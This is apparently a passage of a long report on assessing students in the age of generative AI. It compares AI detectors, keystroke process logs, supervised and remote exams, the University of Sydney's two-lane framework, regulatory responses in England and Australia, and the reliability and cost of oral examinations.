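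A student accused of using AI can do little to dispute a detector's score, because the detector gives neither side any evidence to check. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, points to the copied source. A result of "98% AI-generated" does not necessarily mean a 98% probability that AI wrote the essay. Depending on the product, it could be an estimate of how much of the text looks AI-generated, or a score on an internal scale. A flag from a good detector is a reason to look more closely at an essay, but it is too weak to justify a penalty by itself.

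### Declarations and traffic-light rules

A declaration asks students to state how they used AI. Traffic-light rules tell them beforehand what they may use, typically with red for no AI, amber for limited help such as planning or proofreading, and green for free use. Both depend on honesty, because a teacher who cannot detect AI use cannot tell whether a student broke the rules. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, call this an "enforcement illusion". Barba had seen students in an engineering course paste questions into AI and paste the answers back, and the two argue that unsupervised students will use any available help regardless of the assignment's colour.

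Signed statements don't seem to solve this. The applicants in Isley's study had to declare that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero still flagged at least one essay from 56% of them as mainly AI-written, and a false-positive rate below 1% explains very little of that. Students who know their teachers might be more honest than applicants competing for places, but we would need evidence to assume so.

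Declaring AI use can also count against the writer. The admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. A student who expects the same from a marker has a reason not to declare AI use. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research suggesting that unclear rules and fear of penalties encourage students to hide it. Declarations also do little to reduce the marker's work. Naito (2026) makes this point about patent offices, courts and journals in *Flow-by-Flow*, arguing that reviewers must still treat every submission as possibly AI-generated if nobody can verify disclosures at scale.

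There is still a good case for keeping the rules as guidance, because most students need to know which parts of an assignment to do themselves, and this isn't obvious. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of AI help with grammar, which may be fine in a biology assignment about interpreting data but not in one that tests scientific writing. A short explanation like this is more useful than a colour. A declaration can also give a marker something specific to ask about, but it becomes a problem when a mark, or a claim about what a graduate can do, depends on it being true.

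### What process logs record and how a marker reads them

A process log records the work as it develops, so it contains information missing from the finished text. Logging products follow broadly the same procedure, though the details vary.

1. The student writes in a program that keeps a record. The keystroke logger in Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, noted when the writer pressed and released each key, where the cursor was, how long the writer had paused and what changed in the text. A version history is coarser. It stores successive states of the document, so it shows when a paragraph appeared but not necessarily how. A saved AI transcript contains the student's prompts and the model's replies.
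2. Software summarises the record. Grammarly, which sells writing software, offers a tool called Authorship that colours the text according to whether the student typed it, copied it or took it from an AI. A Grammarly guide for instructors shows a 51-word passage with a label stating that the user generated it with an AI tool and pasted it in, and naming ChatGPT as the source. Turnitin's rival product, Clarity, shows pasted text, typing patterns, construction time and draft history, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025).
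3. The marker looks for anything that fits badly with the finished work, such as a long essay with twenty minutes of writing time, or a difficult argument that arrived in a single paste. Authorship can replay the writing from start to finish, and Clarity plays back the version history, as the University of Florida's *Turnitin Clarity* page explains to its staff.
4. The marker considers innocent explanations. A pasted paragraph may be a quotation, or the student's own notes from another file. If there is an AI transcript, it can show whether the student asked for explanations or for a finished answer, a difference that went with large gaps in quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.
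5. If something is still unclear, the marker asks the student.

Typing patterns help show whether someone composed a text or copied it, because the two are different activities. Crossley and colleagues compared 500 people who composed an argumentative essay with others who copied those essays word for word.

| Average per essay | Composing | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (ignoring those under 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 s | 0.75 s |
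| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Final text as a share of everything typed | 82% | 95% |

People pause and revise more when they compose text than when they copy it, so a log with many pauses and revisions is reasonable support for a student's claim to have written the essay. This support can matter a great deal to a student whom a detector has wrongly flagged, and Grammarly first marketed Authorship to students who feared such accusations. Mills, in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, considers process tracking fairer and more transparent than statistical detection. The student and the marker can at least watch the same replay and argue about what it shows.

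### How accurately keystrokes identify copied text

Crossley's best model misclassified only 3 of 300 essays. The test was easy, though, because the copiers were told to reproduce the text exactly and had no reason to hide the copying.

*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studied people who typed answers with and without ChatGPT. Its F1 scores combine the share of AI-assisted answers that a detection model flags with the share of flagged answers that were AI-assisted. The best score was about 91% when people retyped ChatGPT's answers word for word. When people paraphrased them, scores ranged from 76% to 87% depending on the model. Scores ranged from 54% to 88% when the researchers trained a model on some collections of typing data and tested it on others. A university that buys such a system would be in a similar position,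 since its students were not in the training data.

Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, looks for a more specific sign of thought. Writers usually pause longer before difficult words and sentences. In earlier data, the correlation between difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people copying. Condrey's model combines this with other timing measures. On data from 4,971 writers, it would rank a genuine record above a false one 83% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but far too unreliable for a misconduct case. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, warns that the measure could give wrong results for people who type slowly, write in a second language, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader. People who dictate leave no keystrokes to analyse.

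None of these results shows how often a log would mislead a marker in an ordinary course, where honest students are mixed with dishonest ones who know about the log.

### Why a log is not proof

Retyping is the simplest problem. Mills notes that if a student reads AI text from another screen and types it in, Grammarly's report labels it as human writing, even though the student only typed it. Keystroke analysis may catch plain copying, but Mehta's results suggest it is less effective when students paraphrase.

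People can also fabricate process records. O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning*, guidance for Ireland's Higher Education Authority, warn that AI can simulate the development of a piece of work, especially when the "process evidence" is just more unverified prose. An AI can write a reflective diary or a set of early drafts as easily as an essay. A student can also hand in one respectable AI transcript and leave out another. A record made by the university's software is harder to fake than one the student supplies, but it covers only what happens inside that software.

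Honest work can look suspicious too, because process logs don't record thinking done away from the keyboard. A student may work out an argument on a walk or in a paper notebook, then type it almost without a pause. Crossley and colleagues looked at essays presumed genuine that their model had misclassified, and found writers who made almost no insertions or deletions. They suggest that these writers may have planned well, although AI might also have written the essays, and it is impossible to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

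### Privacy and surveillance

Students who write in an ordinary text editor don't expect teachers to judge the timing of their typing. Condrey argues that a university should therefore collect timing data only with consent, delete the raw data once it has reached a decision, and let students choose an alternative, such as an oral defence, without penalty. Consent is hard to guarantee when the university also awards the marks, and a student who declines may look guilty if most of the class hands over its logs.

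Logging may also change the writing. In *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, Watkins imagines a student who sticks to simple words to hide how hard they find spelling, which would make the essay duller. Potkalitsky goes further in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, arguing that these tools address institutions' anxieties more than they help students learn. That seems too sweeping for a student who chooses to keep a log for their own protection, but it fairly describes compulsory tracking meant mainly to catch people. The Cognitive Integrity Lab at Temple University hopes to verify how people and AI contributed to a piece of work without surveillance or guesses based on style. If it succeeded, that would remove much of the objection.

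### Authorship, effort and understanding

Even a complete and honest log would mainly show who produced the work and how much effort it took. A keystroke log of the programming students in the 2021 research who struggled to explain their own working code would probably have shown them typing every line, with many pauses and corrections. That would have been good evidence that they wrote the code, but a marker would have been wrong to take it as evidence that they understood it. A marker could also wrongly assume a lack of understanding, because a student who pastes in an AI's program and then spends an evening working through it on paper may have learned how it works but leaves a log that looks like cheating.

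Logs contain some indirect evidence of understanding. In Qiao's experiment, return visits to the code were associated with better comprehension. Repeated returns to a difficult passage, or a transcript full of sceptical questions to the AI, make it more likely that someone understood the work. But people can also keep returning to a passage because they are lost, and a record of which files a code reviewer opened is ambiguous in the same way.

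A log is probably most useful for deciding what to ask the student. It can show the marker that a paragraph appeared all at once, or that the student reversed a conclusion the night before the deadline. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend pairing written accounts of process with oral questioning or supervised work for much the same reason. Schnell describes the advantage in statistical terms: an assessor who asks questions live can gather new evidence beyond the fixed set in a finished text, and can choose each question in light of the previous answer.

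## Supervised settings in universities and professional exams

In a supervised assessment, somebody is present while the student works, whereas a marker with a process log has to work out afterwards how the student produced something. Universities call supervised assessment "secure" when the conditions control who does the work and what help they have. The closed-book exam is the best-known kind, but a laboratory demonstration, a supervised clinical placement or a live question session can be secure too.

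### What each control rules out

An exam combines several controls, and each blocks a different way of getting good marks without having the ability being tested. The usual measures include photo identification, limits on leaving the room, a ban on personal items at desks, and searches of nearby areas for hidden notes, according to University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI*.

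| Control | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Somebody else sitting the exam | The right person may still get help |
| Controlled room | Notes, phones and conversations | Some devices are small enough to wear |
| Paper, or a computer locked to the exam software | AI tools, websites and saved files | The candidate may have a second device |
| Invigilation (a person watching) | Help that an observer can see or hear | Some displays are visible only to the wearer |
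| Unseen task | Answers prepared in advance | Questions may leak or be easy to predict |

None of these controls does much by itself. A student at home can paste an unseen question into an AI and have an answer within seconds. A closely watched student who already knows the question can write out an AI's essay from memory. And if nobody checks identity, someone else may sit the exam in the student's place.

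In the worked example at the start, AI raised the share of students without understanding who still produced good work to 90%. An exam that brought this share back to 20% would restore the assessor's confidence that a student who gives a good answer understands the material to 87%. Suppose that one in ten of the students who do not understand smuggle AI into the room and do well 90% of the time. The share then rises from 20% to 27%, and the assessor's confidence falls only to 83%. An exam can therefore be quite informative without being perfectly secure, although honest candidates can still lose places to cheats.

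### Remote exams and the accountancy profession

In remote invigilation, also called proctoring, a person or a program watches the candidate through a webcam, often while other software locks the computer's browser. The candidate controls the room, so they can get around these precautions by using a phone just outside the camera's view. An online test without a locked browser is even less secure. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* describes browser add-ons that answer multiple-choice and short-answer questions without detection. Identity checks are also less reliable online, because a convincing deepfake (an AI-generated imitation of someone's face or voice) could defeat them.

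The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide according to The Accountant, has largely ended the remote exams it introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. From March 2026, all its session-based exams take place in centres, except in countries that have no centre. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives the security of remote exams as the reason. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, also lists medical need as an exception and reports that Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, said cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards.

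The exceptions are reasonable, but they mean ACCA awards the same qualification on evidence of unequal strength. If remote exams are too insecure for a candidate in London, a remote pass from a country without an exam centre is also weaker evidence, even if the candidate is honest.

Much of the burden of the change falls on candidates. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students said that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. Others suspected quite a lot of cheating in remote exams and blamed a minority for spoiling things for everyone else. Some planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall would be hard to interpret, since tired candidates in unfamiliar rooms may also do worse.

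### Wearable devices

Smart glasses are a growing problem for exam centres. Susan Elaine Eaton of the University of Calgary and her co-authors, quoted in University Affairs, describe glasses that project text onto the inside of the lens, where an invigilator cannot see it. A candidate could use them to consult an AI throughout a closed-book exam. Staff can still inspect glasses at the door, so Eaton and her co-authors' view that this makes traditional invigilation obsolete seems too strong. But many candidates wear glasses, and checking every pair takes time and some knowledge of what to look for.

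Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England. In its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (18 November 2026), chief regulator Sir Ian Bauckham told the bodies that run exams to make sure that relevant staff are trained to recognise and respond to the misuse of wearable technology. He wants this training in place for the summer 2027 exams. He also asked each body to explain, before 30 November, what it was doing about the risk and what else it thought necessary, because "we cannot rely on invigilators alone".

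The letter is good evidence that the regulator is worried, but it contains no specific technical remedy and no figures on how many candidates have cheated this way.

A complete ban on electronic devices would be simple, but some candidates need hearing aids, and the University of Sydney points out that manufacturers are adding AI to these too. The university already describes properly secure assessment as expensive, intrusive and inconvenient, and expects the workload to grow. This is one of its main reasons for not trying to secure every assessment.

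### The University of Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney set around 30,000 separate assessments across its courses in 2024 and received over 2.2 million submissions, according to its paper *The Sydney Assessment Framework*. Only about 2,400 of those assessments were formal exams or tests during the semester. Some of the others were already supervised in class, but securing them all would still take an enormous amount of work.

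The university instead sorts assessments into two "lanes". It adopted the new categories for the second semester of 2025.

| | Secure (lane 1) | Open (lane 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To establish what students have learned | To help students learn |
| Place in the degree | Mainly planned across the programme | Mainly within individual units |
| Supervision | In person | Not required |
| Use of AI | The examiner may allow, restrict or forbid it | Teachers cannot forbid or restrict it |
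| Examples | Exams, practical tests, supervised placements, live questions | Essays, data analysis, portfolios, discussions |

The University of Sydney does not let teachers apply traffic-light rules to open work, because it believes unenforceable restrictions damage validity. It compares the possible uses of AI to a menu from which students may choose anything, while teachers recommend the options that are better for learning.

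Secure tasks then have to support a claim about the whole degree. The University of Sydney leaves the details to each programme, but its approach works roughly like this:

1. Staff set out what a graduate of the programme should know and be able to do.
2. They work out which units develop each of these abilities, so that the open assessments give students practice in them.
3. They place secure assessments at important points, such as the end of each year or a final project, and not only just before graduation.
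4. Students have to demonstrate the abilities under supervision. Sydney suggests that some secure tasks could be hurdles, which a student must pass whatever marks they have elsewhere.

In a science degree, for example, students might develop experimental and analytical skills through unsupervised work in several units. A research project near the end of the degree could include an oral examination and a supervised test of those skills, so nobody would need to know how much AI a student had used in earlier reports.

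The worked example shows why a few secure tasks can be enough. Suppose that students who understand pass a secure task 90% of the time and the others pass 20% of the time, and that 60% of students understand. If the results of two tasks are independent, the probability that a student who passes both understands is

$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.6}{0.9^2 \times 0.6 + 0.2^2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.486}{0.502} \approx 0.97.$$

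One pass gives an 87% probability that a student understands the material, and two passes give 97%. However, 19% of the students who understand it would fail at least one of the two tasks, so a system that requires students to pass both needs to allow second attempts, as Sydney recommends. Second attempts also give students who don't understand the material another chance to pass by luck. In practice, the two results are also not fully independent, because a student with smart glasses can use them to cheat in both tasks, and someone who freezes in exams may freeze in both.

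Secure tasks also cannot show competence in anything they don't test. Sydney expects students who let AI do their open work to fail the secure assessments later, but this will happen only if those assessments test what the students skipped. Someone who gave all their statistics assignments to an AI could still graduate if no supervised task required statistics.

Passing a hurdle supports the claim that a graduate reached the pass standard, but their average mark may still include a lot of open work. Sydney reports that some disciplines are considering grading only secure tasks and making open ones pass or fail, which would largely solve this problem. Yet it also suggests weighting open tasks more heavily, since students put more effort into them and marks motivate effort. Both arguments are sensible, but they conflict. The first approach would be more useful to an employer who wants to know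 how good a graduate is, rather than just whether they passed.

### Supervision with AI in the room

Secure assessments can allow AI. In Sydney's example, an architecture student uses an image generator in a supervised mock client meeting, because architects already work with such tools. The examiner knows who is using the AI and can watch how they use it. Such a task measures performance with AI under controlled conditions, rather than the unaided competence that an AI-free exam measures.

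The university also describes a way to combine open and secure tasks. A student prepares a presentation with AI as the open task, then answers live questions about it as the secure one. Assessors can judge the presentation separately from the student's understanding of it, so a polished presentation cannot make up for an inability to explain it.

Employers face a similar choice in job interviews. Some have gone back to meeting candidates in person, and others let candidates use AI during a technical interview. An in-person interview can show whether a programmer understands code without help, while one that allows AI can show whether they can get good code out of an AI and recognise when it is wrong. The interview with AI more closely resembles an AI overseer's job, but only if the AI makes some mistakes during it. Otherwise, a candidate who accepts everything without reading it will look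 as good as one who checks.

### Australian guidance on where to put secure tasks

Australia has national guidance similar to Sydney's model. The country's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), commissioned *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* from Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), who consider it nearly impossible to detect AI use with certainty. A university can therefore permit AI, design tasks where AI makes no difference to whether students demonstrate the learning, or supervise students directly. They add that permitting any AI use in an unsupervised task usually amounts to permitting it for the entire task.

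Lodge and colleagues then compare the ways in which Australian universities arrange secure tasks.

| Approach | Main attractions | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Plan secure tasks across the whole degree | Needs fewer secure tasks and suits professional degrees | Costly to introduce, with few successful examples in flexible degrees |
| Put at least one secure task in every unit and require students to pass it | Quick to introduce, and teachers keep control of their own units | Depends on dozens of separate tasks being secure, with a heavy workload |
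| Group some units together and secure others separately | Lets a university change in stages | May confuse students and leave gaps between the groups |

They prefer planning across the whole degree, and treat a secure task in every unit as a practical interim measure. Planning across the degree makes most sense where everyone studies much the same things, as in medicine. Medical schools were early users of assessment systems that combine evidence from across a programme. In a general arts degree, two students may share hardly any units, so it is harder to find a single task that tests what both should have learned.

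The guidance comes from expert discussion, including a two-day forum, and includes no trial comparing approaches. One of its authors, Danny Liu, works at Sydney, so its agreement with Sydney's policy is not independent confirmation. Lodge and colleagues do explain the drawbacks clearly, and they warn that staff may fall back on timed exams out of familiarity. They think this would reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities. They also advise universities to look carefully at degrees that rely entirely on online or unsupervised assessment.

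TEQSA does not prescribe any of these approaches, but national standards require students to demonstrate the learning outcomes of their course. A university that keeps its unsupervised essays therefore still has to explain how it knows that its students have done so.

### What England's regulators expect

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, reached a similar position in November 2026. It worked with Advance HE, a membership body for higher education, on research that ran from June to September. They held round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews with over 300 people, including 91 students or student representatives. The participants came from at least 127 institutions (McVitty, 2026, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*).

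The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge the assessments are meant to test. Many students do not know what their institution allows, and staff usually cannot tell whether someone has followed the rules. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that some interviewees described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided. Such interviews can show that a problem is widespread and familiar, but they cannot measure how many marks it affects, for which Chirikov's comparison of grades across courses is better evidence.

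The regulator concludes that secure assessments designed to keep AI out will "often be the most effective". It also supports realistic tasks that include AI, if they still measure students' own knowledge and skills. In *Making AI work for students*, a blog post with the same title as the study, Josh Fleming of the OfS and Kathryn Harrison-Graves of Advance HE (2026) give the example of the University of Bath, which requires each assessment either to take place in a closed, AI-free environment or to assume that students will use AI. This division is simpler than Sydney's, which also allows supervised tasks with AI.

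The OfS has not ordered universities to use exams. But Fleming has called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", and the OfS can act if evidence suggests that a university is not meeting its requirements. EconoTimes lists possible measures, including extra conditions of registration, fines and the suspension of some public funding. A university can therefore choose another method, but it has to show that the method works.

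In his letter of 18 November, Bauckham wrote that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and all three A-level English qualifications, which students in England usually take at 18, and will consider other subjects where it sees similar risks. Bauckham did not claim that all coursework is vulnerable, and he did not specify in the letter what would replace the parts that are. The choice of replacement matters because a history student who researches a question over several months learns something that a two-hour exam can't easily test.

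### The dispute over in-person exams

The OfS study provoked an argument within a week. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told a webinar that going back to in-person exams was "the worst thing we could do", and was disappointed that the regulator had mentioned them as a possibly secure method. Josh Freeman, the OfS's strategy manager, replied that the regulator sets a framework and does not tell institutions exactly what to do. Freeman also argued that many current assessments are not fit for purpose, giving the example of a take-home essay that staff check with an AI detector. (The fullest account of the exchange is Turner (2026), in *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams*, although the headline names the wrong regulator.)

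The two sides were partly talking about different things. In *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026), Chris Rust complains that a newspaper summarised the advice as a return to traditional exams. The study uses the word "traditional" only once, when describing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which includes practical tasks as well as closed-book exams. Rust is right about the text, but Coate's worry is still understandable, because a university with little time and money may well choose the secure format it already knows how to run.

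#### Do timed exams measure too narrow a skill?

Critics such as Sarah Aiono, an education company's chief executive quoted in University Affairs, call timed exams a poor proxy for understanding because a student may memorise an answer without being able to use it, or may understand the subject but struggle to write quickly under pressure.

Suppose, in the worked example, that exam pressure lowers the share of students who do well among those who understand the material from 90% to 70%, while 20% of the others still do well. The share of students with good results who understand the material falls only from 87% to 84%, but the share of students with poor results who understand it rises from 16% to 36%. Exam pressure of this kind barely weakens a pass as evidence of competence, but it makes a fail much weaker evidence of incompetence. A university that uses exams as hurdles should therefore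 be slow to treat one failure as final, and could offer a different format the second time.

Other secure formats reduce the problem. In Future Campus' *AI Era Must Not Become Excuse to Default to Low Tech Exams*, Mahmoud Elkhodr, a computing lecturer at CQUniversity in Australia, suggests that one subject might use an oral exam, another a walkthrough of the student's code and another a live demonstration. In a framework Elkhodr helped develop, students openly generate an answer with AI, check it against real sources, revise it and criticise it. They then defend their reasoning in a short supervised session. The earlier steps teach students to judge AI output, but the supervised session provides most of the assurance of competence, because an AI could also write the checks and criticisms.

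#### Should exams remove tools that people use at work?

Elkhodr also objects that closed-book exams are unlike professional work, where people consult others, revise and increasingly use AI. University Affairs asks when graduates need to work unassisted. They may not need to for some tasks, and a supervised assessment with AI is the better test of those. But the experiments on programmers described earlier found that people can do good work with AI while understanding that work less well, so doing well with AI is weak evidence that someone could catch its mistakes. If a job involves catching those mistakes, there is reason to test some knowledge without AI, even if people always use AI on the job.

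#### Are secure assessments fair to disabled candidates?

Timed, supervised assessments increase the need for adjustments such as extra time or a separate room, and universities are already short of suitable space. *The off-ramp*, a post in the Substack newsletter themindfile, argues that Sydney's two-lane system will reverse progress on inclusive education because only the secure lane counts as proof that a student deserves the degree. A student who does well in flexible open assignments but badly in supervised ones could lose a great deal.

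Sydney's reply is to provide adjustments, practice and repeated attempts, and the OfS expects assessment to be accessible as well as secure. Candidates who need adjustments still have the extra burden of arranging them each time. As with AI help for grammar, whether a particular adjustment is justified also depends on what the task is meant to measure.

Unsupervised assessment also has fairness problems. Freeman pointed out that some students can pay for better AI services and may get better marks as a result. An exam without AI removes that advantage, but not other advantages that money can buy, such as tutoring.

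#### Who pays?

Supervision needs rooms, trained staff and time, and candidates may have to travel. Planning secure tasks across a degree reduces the number needed, and Lodge and colleagues think a university may be able to drop some existing exams and use the resources elsewhere. But it has to redesign the degree first, which takes money and the cooperation of many teachers. McVitty agrees that the OfS should hold universities responsible for their standards, but points out that most are trying to change without a roadmap or much money. McVitty thinks advice on how to change would be more useful to them than another account of what they should achieve.

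## Oral examination by people

In an oral examination, or viva, an examiner questions a student live and follows up on the answers. Some vivas cover a whole course, while others cover work the student has already submitted. Wright and Ji (2026) note in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* that the Office for Students wants universities to make more use of secure assessments, including vivas. European business schools are also returning to vivas, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

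### How an examiner questions a student about submitted work

In an invented example, a student wrote a report on attendance at 40 schools. A flood had cut attendance at two of them to 40%, far below the rest, so the student summarised the data with the median (the middle value when the schools are ordered by attendance) instead of the mean.

Good questions are about choices that affect the conclusion, such as the median here, or anything odd in a process log, and can't be answered from the assignment instructions. Examiners with many students usually prepare in advance. The University of Sydney's *‘Tell me what you learned’* describes one business course where examiners draw on a bank of questions to vary the sessions, and another where they ask about a related idea that the student did not mention.

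The examiner starts with a broad question, asking why the student used the median. The student answers at once that the median is robust to outliers (unusually high or low values) and that the flooded schools would have distorted the mean. This is correct, but an AI could have supplied it the night before. The examiner then asks which way the two schools pulled the mean. The student says "down," which is also correct and easy to prepare.

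For the second follow-up, the examiner asks what would happen to the median if the two schools had closed completely, so that their attendance was 0% instead of 40%. The student says that it would fall only slightly, because the median is robust. It would not move at all, because the two schools were already at the bottom of the list and lowering their attendance further leaves the middle value the same. The student seems to have learned that medians are robust without learning how they work.

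One wrong answer under pressure is weak evidence, so the examiner gives the student another chance, perhaps by asking them to write down five numbers and lower the smallest. A student who was only nervous will probably see the mistake. The examiner can then ask the student to predict what deleting the two schools will do to the median, delete them from the spreadsheet, and explain the result. Akbar, Challen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?*, recommend asking for live changes like this because students can rehearse an explanation of finished work. Their report summarises a workshop of about 70 computing teachers.

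Finally, the examiner scores the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each level. The score should take account of hints, because an examiner who is trying to help can easily give the answer away. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a rubric for an AI examiner that human examiners could use too. Students get full credit for a point they raise unprompted or after only general prompting, partial credit if they needed a specific question, and no credit for repeating what the examiner has told them.

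### What live questioning adds and what it misses

A written exam could also include the question about closed schools, but the marker would have to take the answer as it stood. A live examiner can ask what an unclear answer meant and keep asking questions until the student reaches the limit of what they know. Sarne and colleagues argue that "why" and "what if" questions go beyond a prepared explanation, which usually covers only what the work does. A determined student could rehearse by having an AI ask them many "what if" questions, but that much rehearsal would also be quite a good way to study.

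Some evidence suggests that oral answers contain information that written work does not. In *Oral Reports in an Organic Chemistry Laboratory Curriculum*, oral report scores predicted final exam results even after allowing for written report scores, though the sample was small. One teacher at Akbar's workshop reported that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching through it. This is only one teacher's account, and the teacher may have judged who had done their own work partly from how they answered.

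A good viva is still weak evidence that someone could do the work alone. Alakmeh's experiment suggested that students can understand an application without being able to extend it unaided. Asking for a live modification gives some evidence that a candidate can make small changes, but it cannot reproduce a project that took months. The examiner also learns little about the parts of the work they had no time to ask about. A hidden wearable device could also supply answers during the viva.

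An oral exam also does not establish who made the work. A teacher at the workshop described a student who had clearly used AI to write a program but could answer every question about it. The teacher felt that the grade should be lower but could not say why. Others replied that the grade should depend on whether the course allowed AI.

A student can also do the work and then fail to explain it. Some participants had seen students break down on "what if" questions about projects they had completed themselves. The University of Limerick allows for this in its "live review", which exists only to check authorship. According to *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity* (Benini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), reviewers may ask about the student's decisions and how different assumptions would have changed the conclusion, but may not ask new questions about the subject. They treat a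 gap between the written work and the spoken answers as meaningful only if it is substantial and systematic.

### How far examiners agree

Researchers often measure agreement between examiners with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the examiners give identical marks and near 0 if their marks are unrelated. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields. Agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, so the choice of examiner matters much more in some exams than in others.

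Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after standardisation or examiner training. Standardisation can include set questions and scenarios as well as a rubric, so these figures do not isolate the effect of a rubric. About half of the studies also had small samples.

Other evidence suggests that a shared rubric is not enough to make examiners agree. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people marked programming assignments with the same rubric and their agreement was close to zero, although this was written work, not an oral exam. In *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, 151 students each faced two examiners in both a structured and a traditional viva. In the structured viva, the first examiners gave an average of 6.26 and the second 5.78, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). The overall averages in the traditional viva did not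 differ significantly, but this does not make it more reliable, because one of the study's two pairs of examiners differed clearly there too (p < 0.001).

Differences in examiners' severity can decide who qualifies. In a clinical exam for UK doctors, they changed about one pass or fail result in 25, according to research that Challen and Zilles cite. Challen and Zilles are arguing for AI examiners, so they had a reason to look for evidence that people are inconsistent. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, guidance on teaching medical physics, adds that examiners pick out excellent candidates more easily than they distinguish poor candidates from average ones, although a pass/fail exam depends on the second distinction.

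Scripting vivas can make them more consistent, but an examiner who only reads out questions cannot pursue an interesting or evasive answer. A reasonable compromise would be to script the opening questions and the main changes of condition, and let examiners ask for clarification. Training helps examiners apply the same standard. One course at Akbar's workshop used 10 to 15 teaching assistants to interview 200 students about their software projects. The assistants sat in on the first interviews together and practised on projects from earlier years before working separately.

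Even perfect agreement between examiners would leave another problem, because a student may do well on one topic and badly on the next. Sarne and colleagues describe an introductory computing course in which Ellis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral examinations. Students' scores on the two correlated at only 0.34. If $r$ is the correlation between two comparable exams, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ of them:

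$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.34$, two exams give a combined reliability of 0.51, and it takes eight to reach 0.80, a common target for important decisions. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues similarly found that reaching 0.80 requires six to ten cases or examiners. The estimate may be too pessimistic for Ellis's course, because the formula assumes that both exams measured the same thing. If they covered different material, or some students improved in between, the correlation would understate each exam's reliability.

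### What oral examinations cost

The two exams in Ellis's course took 21 staff about 180 hours, or roughly 17 minutes per student for ten minutes of questioning. Eight exams per student would take about 720 hours at the same rate.

Smaller courses can spend more time on each student. *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses* (Ohmann and Novak, 2025) found oral exams practical for classes of about 20. Challen and Zilles cite the same study for a final exam that took 20 hours for 40 students. Newcastle University used two markers for each 20-minute viva in a cohort of 60. Barba and Stegner questioned students in groups, with three staff present.

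| Course | Students | Format | Staff time | Staff time per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues | 628 | Two 5-minute exams | About 180 hours | 17 min |
| Ohmann and Novak | 40 | Oral final exam | 20 hours | 30 min |
| Newcastle University | 60 | 20-minute viva with two markers | 40 hours | 40 min |
| Barba and Stegner | 58 | Half-hour group sessions with three staff | 15 hours | 16 min |

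The last two rows count only the time in the room, so the full costs were higher.

How much a viva adds to teachers' workload depends on what it replaces. The University of Sydney business teachers, whose courses had between 50 and 115 students, found that conducting and marking 10- to 15-minute orals took about as long as marking written assignments had. *What we learned from 400+ Interactive Oral Assessments in STEM*, also from the University of Sydney, compares a ten-minute conversation with the 15 minutes or more needed to mark a 3,000-word report. But a viva doesn't save marking time if someone still has to mark the report.

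Organising vivas takes time too. *Interactive orals at scale*, from HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education research, describes a course in which 230 students each had a ten-minute conversation. The conversations took about 38 hours in total, but the teachers had to book rooms for three weeks, and few of the available rooms were quiet enough for recording.

### The Conversational Exam

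Barba and Stegner designed the Conversational Exam, described in January 2026, for classes of about 60. They examined 58 engineering students in ten half-hour sessions over two days. The exam tests what students learned in the course and does not ask about work they submitted.

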